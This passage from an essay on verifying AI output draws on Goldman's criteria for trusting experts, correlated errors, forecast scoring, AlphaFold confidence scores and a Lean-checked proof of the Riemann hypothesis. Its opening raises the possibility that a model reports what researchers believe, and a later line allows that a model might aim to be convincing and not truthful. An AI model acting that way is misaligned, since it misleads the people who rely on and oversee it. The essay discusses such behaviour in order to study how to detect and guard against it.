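Researchers can look for the problem by testing the system on questions they know more about than the people who trained it. For example, they could train a model on answers from beginners who share a common misconception, then ask about cases where the misconception matters. The model fails if it repeats the beginners' error. The test is useful, but a model that passes might still be reporting what the researchers would believe.

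### How a novice can choose between experts

People faced a version of this problem long before AI. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence, and the table applies each to AI.

| Goldman's evidence | Equivalent for an AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
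| The experts' arguments | Explanations, or a debate between two systems | A wrong answer can come with a persuasive argument |
| Agreement from other experts | Answers from other AI systems | The systems may share errors |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Results from independent evaluators | Evaluators can grade only what they can check |
| Interests and biases | Who built the system and what its training rewarded | A bias doesn't show which answers are wrong |
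| Track record | Accuracy on questions with known answers | The unchecked questions may be different |

Goldman was cautious about judging a claim by how many experts agree with it. If a guru's followers accept everything the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. For the same reason, agreement among ten copies of the same model is not much better evidence than one copy's answer, and even systems from different companies may make similar mistakes.

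Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs to do the same job. Using several programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose two AI systems are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions. Now suppose all the errors fall on the hardest fifth of questions, where each system is wrong a quarter of the time. Even if their errors on those questions are independent, both systems are wrong on 1.25% of all questions, five times as many. The questions people cannot check may well be concentrated in that hardest fifth.

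Goldman placed more hope in track records, because a novice can sometimes verify a claim that they could never have worked out. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still watch the sky that day to check an astronomer's prediction. An astronomer who predicts eclipses correctly can probably answer other questions in astronomy too. People know from long experience which human abilities go together, but that experience can mislead them about an AI, as Llama-2's arithmetic showed.

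### Waiting for the outcome

Goldman's eclipse example also shows that some answers people cannot check now can be checked later. An organisation can record an AI's forecasts with their dates and score them as the outcomes arrive, as the US National Hurricane Center does within days.

Researchers can test longer forecasts sooner by giving a new system only the information available in 2016 and asking it to forecast 2026. The test is fair only if the system didn't learn the outcome from its training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet.

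Scientists can also check a claim's consequences when they can't check the claim itself. In Malone's *AI's black box problem*, the particle theorist Admir Greljo suggests that people could verify an AI's physics by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Another physicist interviewed there considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Reproducing a result can't expose an error that occurs every time, so a successful prediction is better evidence, especially if rival theories predict something else.

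### Confidence scores with a record of their own

In some fields, people have checked how well a system's stated confidence predicts its accuracy. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It also gives each building block a score from 0 to 100, which predicts how closely that part of the structure will match a laboratory measurement. The usual guidance is to expect high accuracy above 90, to treat scores between 50 and 70 with caution, and not to interpret the shape of regions that score below 50.

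A biologist can't check a predicted structure by looking at it, and measuring the real one may take months. But laboratories keep publishing new structures, so researchers can check AlphaFold's confidence scores against structures that were not in its training data. The scores also vary within a single prediction, so a biologist may rely on a protein's high-scoring core and ignore a low-scoring loop at its edge.

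The biologist is still inferring from measured proteins to unmeasured ones. Some proteins are much harder to measure than others, so the measured ones are not a random sample, and a prediction with a high score can be wrong. But the inference is safer than relying on average accuracy, because the score should be lower for unfamiliar proteins. Researchers can test whether it is by looking separately at unusual proteins whose structures were recently determined.

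A chatbot that attaches "90% confident" to a legal opinion has no comparable record unless someone has collected correct answers to similar legal questions. Without those answers, the user can't check the number any more than the opinion itself.

### A proof that people can trust without understanding it

Proof checkers can remove the need to rely on an AI's record. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He made it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. No person could read it all, and according to the German news report *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026), nobody had yet understood it two days after its publication.

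Mathematicians could nevertheless be sure that it was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, using four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. **The formal statement is the right one.** Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof.
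2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file containing the raw proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adds, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because someone could "prove" anything in Lean by adding it as an assumption. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from the company that had produced the proof. That would be a concern if his report were the only evidence, but other people also ran the checks, and anyone with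 a suitable computer can repeat them.

The computer can't decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains, a person still has to read the twenty or so lines that state the results. One line, about the hypothesis itself, comes from Mathlib. Alpöge wrote three others, which concern a generalisation he also proved. Two of those three contain a strict inequality ("greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to") that excludes certain known cases. The website uses Lean to show that the exclusion is necessary, because those cases would otherwise be counterexamples. This addresses a suspicion readers might have that the strict inequality makes the theorem too easy.

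Trust in the proof therefore depends on a few lines that people can read and on checking programs that are far smaller than the proof. It doesn't depend on how often Claude is right. If Claude had produced a thousand faulty proofs before this one, the checkers would have rejected them, and this one would be just as certain. It also doesn't matter whether Claude was trying to be truthful or merely convincing, because persuasiveness has no effect on a proof checker.

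This is a great advance on what Littlewood and Strigini thought possible. In 1993, they saw two problems with relying on proofs: a proof might contain a mistake, and it might describe the real world inaccurately. They hoped that better techniques would greatly reduce mistakes, and Lean's checkers have done so. The second problem rarely arises in pure mathematics, where theorems are about formal objects.

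It does arise almost everywhere else. A company could prove that the software in an insulin pump never exceeds the dose a doctor has set. The proof would not show whether the doctor set the right dose or whether the pump's sensor works. If the doctor chose the dose on an AI's advice, the patient would still have to decide whether to trust that advice, and the AI's success with the Riemann hypothesis would be very weak evidence that the advice was good.
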